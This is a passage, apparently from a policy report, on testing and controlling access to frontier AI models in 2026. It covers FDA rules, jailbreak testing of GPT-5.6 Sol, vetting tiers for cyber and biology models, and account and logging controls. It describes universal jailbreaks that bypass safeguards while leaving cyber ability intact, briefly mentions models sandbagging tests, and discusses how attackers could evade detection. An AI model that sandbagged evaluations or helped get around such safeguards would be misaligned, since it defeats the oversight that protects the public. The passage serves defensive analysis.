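The clearance also limits later changes. In its letter to the company, the FDA (2025) requires a new notification for a major change in intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer can avoid repeated notifications by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests they must pass. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives advice on writing such plans for AI devices.

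UpDoc's plan covers six categories of change, including new insulin products, new languages and new ways to import glucose readings. After any of these changes, the app must still give the same dose for the same inputs and pass all its automated tests. None of the categories mentions replacing the language model, so UpDoc would have to judge whether a new one could significantly affect safety.

### Devices built on general-purpose models in 2026

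Accounts differ on whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses generative AI (AI that produces text or images). McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc announced in June that its app was the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. But in September, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and none that used generative AI. Both statements could be true if the FDA regards UpDoc's app as a dose calculator with a new way to enter data.

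The FDA has also cleared chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many products. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes it as reportedly one of the first of its kind. The software detects and locates abnormalities such as lung nodules, a much narrower output than free text. Tools that draft whole radiology reports have received "breakthrough" designations, which are not authorisations.

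In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices. Manufacturers have usually tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, the paper explains, but for generative devices the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026).

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) compares the alternative under consideration to the way the medical profession assesses physicians. According to the consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, a device would first take a broad set of benchmark tests. Its maker would then confirm the results in a clinical setting, for example by having clinicians judge the device's answers or running it alongside normal care without letting it affect patients.

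The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The law firm Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) notes that this monitoring may have to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own. A foundation-model developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about its model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that this filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its device is safe and effective.

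The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* offers these ideas for comment and stresses that they are neither draft nor final guidance. They also mainly concern performance. In its announcement, the FDA (2026) says premarket testing is meant to find out whether a device "performs as intended". MedTech Dive points out that general chatbots remain outside the FDA's remit, even though many people ask them for medical or psychological help.

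### Evidence for containment

To support a containment claim, testers have to try to make the product do what it should not. This is called elicitation, and its results are only as informative as the testers' effort.

One of OpenAI's tests of Rosalind shows what serious validation involves. The model had to pick out the only one of five similar protein designs that would bind to its target, without being told how many would. All five had high scores from AlphaFold 2, an existing tool that predicts protein structures, so the model could not succeed by relying on those scores. OpenAI also gave Rosalind a computer and a web browser. With four tries per problem, Rosalind scored 3.13%, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had set its threshold for concern at 50%.

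A model's score also depends on how much computation it may use. On a test of correcting errors in laboratory procedures, GPT-5.5 scored 44.1%, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computation when answering, scored 49.58%. An attacker who can use more computation than the tester might get better results from the same product. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

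Where users can fine-tune a product or obtain its weights, testers also need to retrain it and measure how much it costs to restore a missing ability. Restoring the missing ability in the filtered protein models took less than $80 of computing. Rosalind, a version of GPT-5.5 with more biology training, scored 53.31% on laboratory procedures, compared with 44.1% for GPT-5.5. Testing only GPT-5.5 would therefore have understated what it could do with further training.

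Tools can extend a model's abilities too, so testers should attach any that an attacker could attach. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cyber tests on OpenAI models with internet access so that the models could find their own tools. The cyber classifiers were off so that the tests would measure underlying capability. Realistic tests of dangerous abilities can put outsiders at risk, and OpenAI later listed these tests among several incidents in which its models had accessed the public internet during outside evaluations.

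These results apply only to the version tested. The FDA has noted that generative products may depend on models that change often and are not themselves medical devices, so a product can change without any action by its maker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* records that the company assessed dangerous capabilities again in the new versions when it updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026.

Developers do not always repeat every test. For Rosalind, OpenAI relied on its earlier assessment of whether GPT-5.5 could speed up AI research, because the extra training covered only biology. This is reasonable, since speeding up AI research takes much more than biology. Assuming that safeguards had survived the extra training would be riskier, because training on ordinary encyclopedia text was enough to disable a safeguard called circuit breaking.

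### What testers found in GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship, in July 2026 with what it called its most robust safeguards so far. These include refusal training, classifiers that read the model's internal signals as it writes, and a second AI system that judges whether the answer is dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how the safeguards performed against several groups of testers.

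AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs in response to its findings. In every round reported at launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. Some allowed the model to carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also appeared to leave its abilities intact, as measured by public tests of offensive cyber skills. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

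Unlike ordinary attackers, AISI could read the exact policy, the second AI system's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions as they happened, so an outsider would probably need longer. But outsiders can keep trying for as long as the model is available, and only one of them needs to find a method that works.

OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. The company tested the best one it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without it. With the original safeguards on, the jailbreak worked on 10.0% of tasks, and after OpenAI strengthened them it worked on none. These results are good evidence that OpenAI fixed this jailbreak, but AISI's findings show why they are poor evidence that no others remain.

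Figures for separate safeguards are also hard to combine. Sol's own safety training scored 98.1% on cyber prompts taken from real use. The monitoring system caught 80.6% of dangerous cyber cases in a different, deliberately difficult set. Multiplying the two failure rates would give the combined rate, about 0.4% (0.019 × 0.194), only if both figures applied to the same requests and the safeguards failed independently. OpenAI trains the safeguards separately to make shared failures less likely, but a universal jailbreak gets past both.

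The time needed to find a jailbreak may be a more useful measure than whether one exists. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak of the earlier GPT-5.5 in six hours and could not verify OpenAI's final fix. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Davies reports that attackers had beaten every system tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

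### What 3,000 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get a forbidden answer and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and come at random from the requests the product will face, the testers can calculate the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result. Call the true success rate p. The chance of 3,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

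(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of attempts succeed. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But if it is 0.1%, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts can expect about ten successes, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

Testers would need about 584,000 attempts without a safeguard failure to show, with the same confidence, that an attacker with 10,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success. Automated testing could reach that number, but the calculation would still assume that attackers behave like a random sample.

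An attacker looks for unusual requests that a random sample would almost never contain, and uses each refusal to improve the next attempt. A safeguard could withstand millions of typical requests and still fail against one carefully constructed prompt. A 0.1% bound on the failure rate for typical requests gives no guarantee about that prompt.

Attempts are also linked, so treating them as independent can overstate the danger from a crude attacker and greatly understate the danger from a skilled one. Ten thousand small variations on a trick the classifier recognises may all fail for the same reason. But once an attacker has found a universal jailbreak, later attempts mostly succeed.

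Detection can improve the provider's position. Suppose again that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and that each failure has a 2% chance of getting the account closed. The attacker continues until one or the other happens, so the chance of succeeding first is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4.8%.

The average account would last about 48 attempts, so very few would reach 10,000. But an attacker with ten accounts has a 39% chance of at least one success, and an attacker with fifty has a 91% chance. The benefit of detection therefore depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

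The 2% figure is also illustrative. OpenAI may review, restrict or close accounts that show a pattern of dangerous requests, but its published figures do not give the chance of detection per attempt. A skilled attacker would lower that chance by testing prompts that look harmless or by practising on another model.

### Whether to ask for proof of absence

A developer could object that requiring proof of containment would rule out every product. OpenAI thinks every model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and the FDA asks device makers for reasonable assurance of safety, not certainty.

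The objection is correct for chatbots and other products that accept and produce free text, because nobody can test every conversation. It is less convincing for products with a small set of possible outputs. If X-ray software can return only a list of findings and their positions, it cannot write malware, whatever image a user supplies. The developer can prove this by checking the code between the model and the user. This proof would not apply if someone stole the foundation model's weights and ran them without that code.

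For products that produce free text, a more practical standard is added risk, meaning how much more an attacker could do with the product than with what is already available. The 510(k) route similarly compares a new device with an existing one. OpenAI applied such a standard when it tested whether Rosalind could design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins. It compared Rosalind's designs with those from Ledidi, a free tool. Rosalind had to win 80% of the comparisons to reach the threshold for a significant capability, and it won 13.64%.

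Measuring added risk is possible, and it keeps a harmless failure from counting against a product. If a patient persuaded UpDoc's language model to write an essay, the patient would gain nothing that free chatbots don't offer. Anthropic reasoned the same way when it compared answers from the Fable 5 bypass with those of weaker models.

But the result depends on what the product is compared with. An attacker could use Rosalind and Ledidi together, so testing one against the other may understate what Rosalind adds. Each new release also raises the baseline, so ten releases could each add little to what came before but add a great deal together. A regulator could limit this by comparing new products with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with what is on the market now.

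Added risk, like Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks, works best for known failures, but a developer also has to consider undiscovered ones. The best way to do this is to measure what the model adds to existing tools with its safeguards off, because the CyberGym result shows that a good jailbreak can leave almost all of a model's ability intact. If the model adds little, an undiscovered jailbreak matters little. If it adds a lot, the developer cannot justify giving it to everyone just because attacks on its safeguards failed, and also needs monitoring, vetting or both. OpenAI relies mainly on vetting for Rosalind, giving access only to organisations it has approved. It trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and does not use automated monitors to block answers in real time.

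## Who is admitted to each tier

OpenAI's vetting for GPT-Rosalind has to rely on indirect evidence, because a developer cannot observe what an applicant intends to do. It has to infer this from things it can check, such as a passport, an employer or a security system.

### What developers and governments check

| Criterion | Typical evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government ID, business registration | What the applicant wants the model for |
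| Institution | Field of work, internal oversight | Whether every employee is trustworthy |
| Stated purpose | A description of the planned work | Whether the applicant will keep to it |
| Security of accounts and premises | Access controls, protection against intruders | Whether a skilled attacker could still get in |
| Nationality | Citizenship, location of the organisation | Whether the user is honest or competent |
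| Government approval | A decision by officials | The reasons, if officials keep their criteria secret |

Proof of identity is the cheapest evidence to collect. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) estimates that established identity services cost less than $2 per user. A verified name reveals little about a user's plans, but it leaves a trail for investigators and may deter people who want to stay anonymous.

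A developer can vet an institution instead of each of its users. In *Request access*, the application form for the preview of GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI asked organisations for legitimate research with clear public benefit, a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person responsible for safety. The person submitting the form also had to pass a government ID check. Approved organisations then chose which of their scientists could use the model, so OpenAI relied on their judgement of people it had not vetted.

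An attacker who cannot pass the vetting can try to take over the account of someone who has, so an honest organisation with weak security may be a poor candidate for access.

Governments restrict access by nationality because they worry about rival states and because export law distinguishes between countries, although nationality is a weak guide to a person's honesty. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to all foreign nationals, however well Anthropic had vetted them. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) describes a narrower use of nationality. Since 30 November, verified American public-sector security teams have been able to use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, an Amazon cloud region that US citizens operate. They can use it on work covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American export rules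 for defence technology.

### How many mistakes a good check makes

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a tier and 100 of them are malicious. The developer's check stops 95% of the malicious applicants but wrongly rejects 10% of the others.

| Applicants | Admitted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 89,910 | 9,990 | 99,900 |
| All | 89,915 | 10,085 | 100,000 |

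The check reduces the share of malicious users from 1 in 1,000 applicants to about 1 in 18,000 admitted users. But it refuses 9,990 legitimate applicants, who make up more than 99% of the people it refuses.

The check refuses about 105 legitimate applicants for each malicious one it stops (9,990 / 95). It is worthwhile only if stopping one malicious user prevents more than 105 times as much harm as refusing one legitimate user causes. A check on a model that could help design a pandemic virus would easily meet that condition, and even the five malicious users who got in might be too many. A check on a model only slightly better than free tools at finding software flaws might not.

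An appeal process would help people who were wrongly refused, but it would also admit more malicious users. Suppose that reviewers reconsider every refusal, admitting 80% of the legitimate applicants and, by mistake, 10% of the malicious ones. The number of legitimate applicants refused would fall to 1,998, and the number of malicious users admitted would rise from 5 to about 15.

Attackers can also apply more than once. If each application by a malicious person has an independent 5% chance of approval, ten applications under different names have about a 40% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Reliably detecting repeat applicants is therefore more useful than the 95% rejection rate alone would suggest.

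These numbers are invented. Real error rates are hard to measure, because a developer seldom finds out what a refused applicant would have done.

### Choosing defenders by need and competence

A strategy called differential access asks which defenders most need a cyber model, as well as who might misuse it. It offers developers three approaches, from least to most restrictive:

- Promote access: the developer makes the model widely available, sometimes by publishing its weights, and may pay or help particular defenders to adopt it. This suits models with modest cyber skills.
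- Manage access: the developer gives verified defenders a more capable or permissive version and keeps stricter safeguards for everyone else. This suits medium and some higher risks.
- Deny by default: the developer admits only a few selected defenders. This suits models that could, for example, give criminals the hacking skills of a state.

A developer can combine the approaches, and can move a model to a less restrictive one as defenders repair the flaws it finds.

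Under the last two approaches, the developer considers how well each defender could use and protect the model, and how much damage an attack on that defender would do. A large maker of operating systems ranks high on both. An attack on a small water utility could also do serious damage, but the utility may have nobody who can run the model safely, so the developer may have to reach it through a security company.

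Limiting access to selected organisations has drawbacks even when the developer chooses them well. Vetting slows legitimate defenders, and approved organisations become attractive targets for theft. Large companies are more likely to qualify, so their advantage over small ones may grow. If restrictions last too long, attackers may get similar models elsewhere while most defenders are still unprepared.

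### Choosing users by the question they ask

Daybreak and similar programmes approve a user for a whole tier. Wybitul proposes to attach the requirement to particular kinds of knowledge instead:

1. Experts divide sensitive material in a field into categories according to risk.
2. The provider sets a verification requirement for each risky category.
3. A classifier identifies the category of each answer while the model is writing it.
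4. If the user lacks the required credential, the system refuses and explains which one is missing. If the category is uncertain, it may answer but log the exchange for review.

In the proposal's example, anyone could ask about basic pathogen biology. Gene-editing protocols would require an identity check, and questions about the features of a virus's surface that antibodies recognise would require a biosafety certificate.

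The proposal would make it harder to split a dangerous request into innocent-looking parts. A model with current safeguards may refuse to explain how to make a virus evade the immune system but answer the narrower questions that lead there. An attacker would need credentials for those questions too.

Wybitul argues that the scheme can help legitimate users with little inconvenience. If a provider required verification only for requests it now refuses, users would lose nothing, and some would gain answers. Requiring it for requests that models now answer would be more inconvenient, but even requiring it for every question about pathogens would affect an estimated 0.85% of queries.

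The burden would fall more unevenly than that average suggests, because a virologist might encounter the requirement all day. The claim about safety is also weaker than the claim about usefulness. A provider that refuses a request from everyone gives nobody the answer, but one that accepts credentials could give it to someone with a stolen credential or to a malicious expert. A biosafety certificate shows that its holder has learned to handle pathogens, which is little evidence of good intentions.

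Wybitul also acknowledges that linking requests to real names creates a risk of surveillance, that researchers in some countries cannot get the necessary certificates, and that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that legitimate researchers need. The most ambitious version of the proposal, which remains theoretical, would use gradient routing and distillation to confine each category of knowledge to a separate part of the model, so that anyone who avoided that part would also lose the knowledge.

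### OpenAI's three levels of cyber access

OpenAI now runs its Trusted Access for Cyber programme under the name Daybreak. According to OpenAI's help page, as it stood in late November 2026, there are three levels:

- Standard access gives ordinary users general-purpose models with standard safeguards, for work such as code review, patching and planning for possible attacks.
- Daybreak Blue gives approved individuals and organisations fewer refusals on some general-purpose models. It is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to attacks and checking that patches work.
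- Daybreak Red gives approved organisations fewer refusals on more models, and access to specialised cyber models. It is for authorised break-in tests, exploit development and vulnerability research.

| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
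| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for organisations that already had access |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for all Red organisations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval for this model |

Blue users can therefore use the newer general-purpose models, but with the same safeguards as the public. OpenAI says it is working on reduced refusals for Blue users of Astra. Some safeguards still apply to Red users, and administrators have to enable the reduced refusals before anyone in an approved organisation can use them.

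Individuals can apply for Blue but no longer for Red, although a few may have Red access as an exception. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) described both tiers as open to approved individuals. An independent researcher who develops exploits professionally now needs an approved organisation to apply for Red.

The programme's published criteria leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Approved users may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and may not build Daybreak into products for their own customers.

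OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows how an earlier version of these tiers handled similar requests. When a user asks for a program that exploits a known flaw in web software, ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and suggests safer alternatives, such as a tool for finding vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the program but refuses when the user asks to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and tests it on a deliberately vulnerable service.

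### Willingness and skill

OpenAI measured the difference between the tiers with an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. It records how often a model responds to requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login, gaining higher privileges on a computer, or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
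| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

The test measures willingness, not skill. A model that always refused would score zero even if it were the best hacker in the world.

Separate tests of skill gave mixed results. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym, which tests turning known flaws into working exploits, and was also better at finding new flaws and judging their severity. Sol did better on a test that included writing reports on the flaws, perhaps because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter ones. Sol also did better on a harder exploit task with a limit of 300 turns, although the gap narrowed when both models had 600.

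OpenAI says Blue removes the separate system that screens cyber requests to Sol, but the model's own refusal training remains. In the completion test, that training alone stops almost all of the most sensitive requests. The test contains the kinds of work for which OpenAI created Red, so Blue can still be useful for other work.

Specialised models have since become more capable as well as less likely to refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI rated the new model's cyber capability as "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, and says the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't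 refuse. An attacker approved by mistake would therefore get a more capable model than in May.

Defenders complain about being kept out of the less restricted tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had faced high refusal rates from the leading models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that some researchers think Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download open-weight models and remove their guardrails. How serious the disadvantage is depends on how close those open models are to Astra and GPT-6 Cyber in capability. If they are far behind, Blue users lose convenience but still have better tools than most attackers.

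### Biology: GPT-Rosalind and other restricted tools

GPT-Rosalind's vetting has to be stricter about institutions than Blue's, because OpenAI trained the model not to refuse advanced biology questions. The model still refuses malicious requests when answering them would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets out three principles for admission: beneficial use, strong governance and safety oversight, and controlled access with good security. According to the model's system card, OpenAI verifies the businesses that apply and screens them for compliance. Government bodies have a separate route for approved work on biodefence, biosafety and public health.

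When the programme launched in April, only qualified business customers in the United States could apply. On 11 September, OpenAI ended the preview and opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices from October. OpenAI earns money from the organisations it approves, which gives it a reason to be lenient in approving them, though serious misuse of the model would also badly hurt the company.

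OpenAI restricts access to its specialist biology model. Researchers who do not qualify can still use its public general-purpose models with a free plugin, which makes those models more useful for biology by connecting them to more than 50 biological databases and tools.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement. TrustList's software directory entry *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists three ways to obtain the model: a Life Sciences Verification Program, a Cyber Verification Program and a security product for business customers. Organisations that want the model for general software or office work cannot apply.

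The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has proposed a managed-access framework for biological AI tools. Managed access is difficult for the many genome and protein models from university laboratories. A laboratory that now publishes its model's weights would have to host the model or control downloads, and find someone to assess applicants.

### Selection by invitation

Anthropic started with a much smaller group for its Mythos models. In Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, it chose organisations whose software many people depend on and gave them Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws. The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK banks* lists 12 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and 40 organisations with access in total. Later reports put the first group at about 50. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million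 in usage credits, so cost was less of a barrier for them.

On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to its Claude Mythos preview, including power, water, telecom and healthcare providers. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes Anthropic's reasoning that "a successful attack on their codebase could be catastrophic". For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

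Inviting users avoids much of the screening problem, because the developer can start with organisations such as national power network operators, hardly any of which are likely to be malicious. It still has to worry about dishonest employees and stolen accounts. Invitations also leave out competent defenders who are too small or obscure for the developer to notice.

The chosen organisations seem to have benefited. Anthropic says that some of them reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The consultancy Booz Allen says that one analyst used the model to review eight production systems in twelve days, which would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. These are the participants' own accounts, but they give an idea of what an excluded defender may lose.

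Anthropic has since moved towards granting access by application and through intermediaries. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, published in August, it announced that Mythos 5 was available in its Claude Security product and would soon be in partners' security tools. It also planned to expand its Cyber Verification Program, to which organisations apply.

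Google began its own restricted release on 30 September. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that the company offered its new general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, first to cybersecurity partners in its Fairwind programme. Google vets each organisation, limits access to approved teams, and forbids partners to resell or share it. Paying API customers and subscribers to its most expensive plan were to get access next, at an unspecified date. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* adds that Google intended to use the early testers' experience to improve Argon's safeguards before the wider release.

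### Users selected by the US government

The US government began to take part in these decisions in June 2026. An executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary process in which officials can examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, a classified threshold determines which models the order covers, and the government sees them before any other trusted partner.

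The government was soon approving a model's customers as well as getting an early look at it. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners approved by the Trump administration. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that there were roughly 20 partners and that OpenAI had not named any of them. OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected to it, saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It released Sol to the public in July.

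Officials may have intelligence about an applicant that a company cannot obtain, and they can weigh national interests that a company has no authority to judge. But neither the approved customers nor the reasons for approving them were public, so outsiders could not tell whether the selection reflected security, commercial influence or political favour. The government had forced Anthropic's models offline the same month, so OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse.

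The voluntary process has continued, and Google was taking part in it when the company announced Argon in September, although Google ran the Fairwind programme itself. The approval of individual customers for Sol therefore looks more like a temporary measure than a settled system, but it set a precedent that the government could use again.

### Access for other countries

A country that does not share its most capable general-purpose models abroad can still share narrower products. The developer might give foreign hospitals a diagnostic tool, or release a weaker security tool derived from the restricted model. It could also use the restricted model to test another country's systems, with permission, and provide a list of flaws to repair. The foreign organisation would benefit from the model without being able to use it for anything else.

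The last arrangement is particularly good at giving the recipient the benefit without the capability, but it requires a great deal of trust, because the recipient has to let a foreign company or government search its systems for weaknesses and believe that it will report all of them. Sharing applications requires less trust but leaves the recipient dependent on a supplier that can withdraw them.

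Developers have also shared their restricted models with selected foreign organisations. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's powerful AI* repeats a Financial Times list of countries in the June expansion of Glasswing. The list includes India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and several European countries, but no country in Africa or Latin America. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

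RUSI complains that a "narrow few" are deciding who may use these models, when and on what terms. It accepts that tiers have good reasons behind them but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and how people who are refused access can appeal. It contrasts the American order's classified threshold with the EU's AI Act, which gives European regulators access to models under published powers. It argues that "trusted partner" is a political label until someone defines the access it confers.

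The commentary exaggerates in describing every country except the United States as shut out, since Glasswing has foreign partners. Its point about dependence is stronger, because the June shutdown showed that allied users could lose a model overnight through a decision in Washington that they had no say in.

Exclusion may also weaken the control it is meant to provide. RUSI expects restrictions to push other governments towards national models and open-weight ones, which no foreign supplier can switch off. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. British companies, including BAE Systems, have announced plans for a "fully sovereign" model. National pride and commercial interest would encourage some of this anyway, so it is hard to say how much access restrictions contribute.

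RUSI wants developers and governments to agree soon on common terms for levels of access and to publish what a trusted partner must do to qualify, leaving formal standards until later. It also wants access to be time-limited and restricted to what the work requires. Published criteria would help honest applicants in every country prepare, but dishonest applicants could also use them to work out what to fake.

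## How the limits of a tier are enforced

The provider vets an organisation before it uses the model. After granting access, the provider has to make sure that only approved people use the model, through approved accounts and for approved work. OpenAI's published conditions for Daybreak cover this process from an organisation's application to the possible loss of its access.

### From application to first request

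An organisation starts by filling in a form. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the identity-checking service Persona then contacts it to verify the business, and OpenAI runs its own checks. The approval lists the models, users and accounts it covers, but an administrator must enable the reduced refusals before they take effect.

For staff who use ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the owner of the company's workspace enables Daybreak for chosen roles or groups. For software that uses the models through the API, an owner of the company's API account enables it one project at a time. A project is a part of that account with its own API keys, the secret strings that programs send to identify themselves. Someone who owns only the project cannot change the setting, and nobody can enable Daybreak for the default project.

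Even then, staff who sign in to Codex with ChatGPT must turn Daybreak on before making a request. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, a program that doesn't specify a tier gets standard refusals, whereas with earlier models it got the highest tier available to it.

These switches guard against accidents, such as a company's public chatbot running on a model that refuses less. In June 2026, OpenAI required customers to reserve a whole organisation account or workspace for internal security work. Project switches provide a similar separation with less effort, but they depend more on the administrator choosing the right project.

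### Protecting accounts and keys

Organisations with Daybreak Red must make their staff use single sign-on, logging in through the organisation's own central system. When an employee leaves, the organisation can close one account and end access to everything connected to it. This is only as secure as the organisation's login system, and OpenAI's onboarding guide doesn't require staff to have hardware keys.

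Individuals with Daybreak Blue need a hardware security key, a small device that proves its owner is present by answering a challenge from the website. The answer works only for the genuine site, so a fake login page collects nothing that a thief can reuse. OpenAI requires a key whose secret can't be copied to another device, and it checks signed information from the key about its model. It also turns off passwords and text-message codes for these accounts. In August, OpenAI gave existing users until 1 September to comply, then later moved the deadline to 1 October.

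Account recovery is slow by design, because a thief could otherwise pose as an owner who had lost a key. A user who has lost every sign-in method must enter a saved recovery key and wait 48 hours. Support staff cannot bypass the process, so a user who has also lost the recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

A hardware key protects a person's login but not an API key, which a programmer can accidentally publish in code. OpenAI therefore requires a network address list by default for API use of GPT-6 Cyber. The customer lists the internet addresses its systems use, and requests from anywhere else fail. OpenAI recommends such lists to reduce the damage from a leaked key.

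The lists also have gaps. Each can hold up to 50 addresses or address ranges. OpenAI notes that a project's list replaces the organisation's list, so a carelessly broad project list would cancel a strict organisation-wide one. An attacker who has taken over a computer inside the company's network would also pass the check.

### Why providers keep records

All these controls establish who is asking, and from where. The provider has to examine the requests to find out whether an approved user is doing something harmful, and some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will get through. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a subtler example from Aleah Houze of OpenAI, in which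 someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule is meant to catch such patterns. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule applied to six models by November, three versions each of Fable and Mythos. If a customer's settings don't allow retention, the API rejects the request. A company can turn retention on for one workspace and leave it off in the others.

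By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows flagged conversations to be kept for up to two years, even for customers whose conversations are otherwise not retained. An attacker could still spread the work over several months, and if nothing triggered a flag, reviewers would never see more than the last 30 days of it.

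### Retention and confidentiality

Many banks, hospitals and law firms had bought AI services under zero data retention terms, which require the provider to discard each prompt and answer after processing it. Some of them must follow rules about who may see privileged legal advice or reports on drug safety. A company that lets a new supplier store such data may also have to notify its own customers and change its contracts. Axios quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic expected the 30-day rule to be unpopular and to pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

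OpenAI chose not to follow. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a system called Private Safety Processing, which works as follows:

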